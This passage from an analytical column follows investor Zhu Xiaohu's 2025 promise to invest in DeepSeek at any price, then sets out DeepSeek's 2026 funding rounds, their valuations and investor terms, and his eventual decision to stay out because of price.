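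Zhu expects applications to take off in 2027, a year later than he had previously forecast. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he and two executives, from Ant Group and Xiaomi, predicted an explosion of AI applications "next year", according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhu Xiaohu* (2025). In 2026 he could point to fast growth in coding and video, and he told 饶 that large-scale commercial use had begun, but he still placed the explosion a year away. He attached no revenue figure to either forecast, so it will be hard to judge whether he is right about 2027.

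Conditions for independent startups looked poor in the meantime. In September 2026 the technology site Leiphone opened *流沙之上* (2026), its profile of three Chinese founders, by warning that independent application companies may have less room to survive than at any time in two years. Some investors who are enthusiastic about AI have also become wary of these companies. According to 定焦One's *AI越好用，投资人为什么越谨慎？* (2026), Jing Tao, founding partner of the venture firm Dawu, keeps five computers around China running AI agents that handle his work, but he is especially cautious about investing in AI applications.

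## His promise to invest in DeepSeek and what happened when it raised money

Zhu promised to invest in DeepSeek, which trains foundation models, while he was telling founders to leave such models to others. In his podcast interview with Zhang Xiaojun, he said he would certainly invest, at any price, if the company ever opened to investors. He also said DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI and might be showing a low form of consciousness. This was a big departure for him, because he had spent two years asking model companies how they would make money.

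The podcast is dated 7 February 2025, but DoNews places the promise in a March interview with Tencent News, so either the column has the wrong month or Zhu said it twice. DoNews quotes him saying "我肯定会投！" ("I'd definitely invest!") and that he would take part "不管多少钱" ("however much money it took"). The second phrase could refer to the company's valuation or to the size of his cheque, and he set no limit on either. DoNews reads it as a remark about price.

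Zhu's remark about consciousness was an outside user's impression, based on little more than what the model wrote, including the reasoning R1 displays before it answers. That is weak evidence, because a model trained on a huge amount of human writing will sound like a person thinking whether or not it has any experience. His AGI remark is also weaker than it first sounds, since he said he "almost" believed.

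Zhu said he wanted to invest to witness the arrival of AGI, which has little to do with his usual test of whether a company has paying customers. He didn't need shares for that, since DeepSeek gives its models away and anyone can watch them improve. GSR invests other people's money as well as its partners' own, and those people presumably expect a financial return.

### No shares for sale

Zhu did not have to put up any money when he made the promise, because DeepSeek was funded by Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund reportedly manages more than 70 billion yuan and earns a profit of about 5 billion a year, according to 虎嗅's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026).

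Chen reported in *DeepSeek frenzy leaves China's venture capitalists on the AI sidelines* that no Chinese venture capital firm was known to hold a stake in DeepSeek. Baidu Venture, an investment firm started by the search company Baidu, had an office one floor above DeepSeek's in Beijing and was on friendly terms with it, but hadn't been able to invest. Neither had Alibaba, which has its headquarters in DeepSeek's home city and had already backed Moonshot and MiniMax.

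Many other people also wanted shares. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described Liang dismissing requests to invest. He was reportedly reluctant to take money that might stop DeepSeek from keeping its models open and free. Zhu was therefore promising to pay any price for shares that Liang apparently did not want to sell.

*Chinese VCs Whiffed on DeepSeek. Do They Still Matter?*, a venture investor's March 2025 column in Sixth Tone, argued that DeepSeek had been a poor fit for venture capital anyway. Venture funds do best with companies that have a clear route to revenue or a stock-market listing, and DeepSeek had neither. Investors might also have pushed it to chase users and sales at the expense of research. If Liang had sought funding in 2023, Zhu would probably have turned him down for the same reasons he gave about other model companies.

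### The first round

Liang changed his mind in 2026. By then, according to 虎嗅, large companies were offering DeepSeek's core researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million. DeepSeek had no mature share-option scheme to keep them. An outside funding round helps because it puts a price on the options. DeepSeek was also moving its V4 models from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, and a single training run now cost more than US$500 million.

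The round closed in June. 投中网's *DeepSeek投后估值接近4000亿元* (2026) put it at about 51 billion yuan (US$7.5 billion) and the company's valuation at nearly 400 billion yuan, including the new money. Liang himself was the largest investor, with about 20 billion. Tencent put in about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and a related fund put in about 5 billion. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith each put in about 3 billion. Two smaller investment firms put in 1.5 billion each, and the state's AI investment fund put in about 980 million.

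Other reports gave lower figures. TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that DeepSeek raised more than US$6.7 billion at a valuation above US$50 billion. Jiemian News's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) also gave a valuation above US$50 billion, which it converted to about 338 billion yuan. The reported valuations therefore range from roughly 340 to 400 billion yuan.

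The terms were unusually hard on investors. Almost all of the outside money went into a partnership that Liang manages, and those investors got no votes or board seats and agreed not to sell for five years. Only the state AI fund holds its shares directly, with a vote and no restriction on selling, according to *DeepSeek的悖论* (舒书, 2026). The essay notes that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed the terms and that media accounts differed on the details.

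These terms are better suited to an investor who wants to witness AGI than to one who wants to manage risk. In the leaked record of his meeting with investors, Liang called consumer and business products by-products of pursuing AGI, though he also said that DeepSeek had to earn enough to survive.

### "Beyond our range"

GSR wasn't among the reported investors. DoNews quotes Zhu explaining that the valuation was already beyond GSR's range and made no sense for the firm ("这个估值已经超过我们的射程了，对我们没有意义"). The column, published on 23 September 2026, says only that he made the remark recently. It may come from his interview with 饶 eight days earlier, which the column also draws on.

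The arithmetic supports him. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, 1% of DeepSeek cost 4 billion yuan, or about US$590 million. One of Zhu's old US$250,000 first cheques would have bought about 0.0004% of the company. Stakes that small were not on offer directly, since even the smallest private investors in the round put in about US$220 million each.

Venture investors often hope a successful company will return ten times their money, because many of their other investments fail. For investors who bought shares at a valuation of 400 billion yuan, DeepSeek would have to be worth 4 trillion yuan, or about US$590 billion, if it issued no more shares. But the second round issued enough new shares to reduce earlier shareholders' stakes to about 83% of their previous size, which raises the required valuation to roughly 4.8 trillion yuan.

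A less ambitious investor could accept a lower return. IT桔子's *起跑线还没过呢，香槟就开了* (2026), a sceptical essay from a Chinese investment-data company, says that venture funds look for returns of 20% to 30% a year. At that rate, an investment would grow to about 2.5 to 3.7 times its original value over the five-year lock-up. DeepSeek would need to be worth 1 to 1.5 trillion yuan by 2031 to deliver this, before accounting for any dilution.

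All of this is possible. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a market value of more than US$1.2 trillion, according to 投中网, so DeepSeek at 4 trillion yuan would be worth about half as much. But investors in June were already paying for a lot of growth. IT桔子 cites a forecast of about US$700 million for DeepSeek's annualised revenue in 2026, which makes a US$50 billion valuation more than 70 times revenue. On its figures, the multiple was about 34 for OpenAI and 30 for Anthropic. The essay concludes that shareholders might do badly even if DeepSeek does well, because they had already paid for much of its success.

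DeepSeek's annualised revenue then doubled in about three months, reaching US$1 billion by October, according to 钛媒体. In the first seven months of 2026, it had a net loss of more than 700 million yuan on revenue of about 475 million yuan, with a gross margin of 44.6%.

"Beyond our range" describes GSR rather than venture capital in general, since IDG and Monolith both found the money. According to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), Monolith invested about 7.5 billion yuan in the second round through a fund whose backers included 13 listed companies, among them the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. In principle, Zhu could also have tried to raise a fund for this one deal, but GSR usually starts with small cheques and would have had to become a different sort of business to do it.

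### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July, at a price even further out of Zhu's reach. 虎嗅 reported in October that the company first planned to raise 50 billion yuan and then doubled the amount. It ultimately raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Tencent and the CATL group put in 10 billion yuan each. Once again, investors put their money into a vehicle that Liang controls and got no votes. At this valuation, a 1% stake cost about 6.2 billion yuan, and a tenfold return would require DeepSeek to be worth more than 6 trillion.

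Part of the extra money was for chips. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan in China, according to 钛媒体, and DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended badly. The reserve was a sensible precaution because Zhipu and MiniMax had already lost much of their market value. Those losses are also a reason for an investor to hesitate before buying in at such a price.

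The investment vehicle added more than 30 new partners to its company registration on 17 November, according to 中新经纬's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026). STAR Market Daily published the names and percentages of all 31 outside entities that took part, and GSR isn't one of them. The list does include several other venture firms, among them IDG, Gaorong and Legend Capital.

The smallest stake, 0.2045% of the vehicle, belongs to one of three CATL-linked funds. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653%, so that fund must have put in a little over 210 million yuan, or about US$32 million. That is still more than 120 times the size of the first cheques Zhu used to write.

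Xiaohongshu, which Zhu backed early, holds 0.9565% of the vehicle and, by the same calculation, paid about 1 billion yuan for it. If GSR still owns shares in Xiaohongshu, it indirectly owns a very small part of DeepSeek. The register doesn't show everyone who put money into the 31 entities, so a small indirect holding through one of the others is also possible. But it would be odd for Zhu to want one after saying that the valuation made no sense for his firm.

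### Whether he broke his word

Taken literally, Zhu broke his promise to invest in DeepSeek. He had said he would definitely invest, whatever the price, but when the company opened to investors, he stayed out because of the price. DoNews similarly says that the technology changed his attitude but the price then kept him from investing.

Zhu might not have been able to invest anyway. DeepSeek wanted investors who could help its business, screened the people behind the funds, and gave first-round investors priority in the second round. A source told STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek had rejected one backer whom several funds wanted, and that requests for better terms mostly failed. It isn't known whether GSR asked for shares or whether DeepSeek would have sold it any. These obstacles do little to excuse Zhu from his promise, because he gave the valuation as his reason for not investing.

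Zhu's promise to invest "at any price" was probably a way of saying how impressed he was. He made it soon after R1 came out, when DeepSeek wasn't selling shares, and he named no amount. A fund manager can't responsibly commit other people's money at any price, and it is hard to believe that Zhu of all people thought he could.

His decision in 2026 seems to follow his usual rule on price. He told 饶 that it was unrealistic to expect to catch every opportunity. In the same interview, he called a 400-billion-yuan valuation for the robot maker Unitree "too exaggerated", and DeepSeek's reported valuation in June was almost the same. He said he would take the risk on humanoid robots at the right entry price, but that every company in the field had become too expensive this year.

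The lock-up made DeepSeek an even worse fit for Zhu's views. He had predicted that no independent model company would exist by 2029, but first-round investors can't sell until 2031. He also told Rao that 2026 might be the last year in which foundation models made a good story for investors. Investing at a valuation of 400 billion yuan would have meant betting against both forecasts, without voting rights.

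So the promise is best understood as sincere excitement that he never turned into an investment policy. It is still fair to hold it against him a little, because he chose the words "definitely" and "however much", which made him sound more converted than he was. A promise to invest at a sensible price would have been easier to keep, though it would have attracted less attention.

Zhu's refusal has already cost him a paper gain. The second round valued DeepSeek at about 510 billion yuan before the new money, so first-round shares had risen by between a quarter and a half in a few months, depending on which June valuation is right. DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market, which 郑 reports was confirmed by a person familiar with the matter. A listing would provide the exit that Zhu had complained model companies lack, but under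 the reported terms most first-round investors would have to wait until 2031 to use it.
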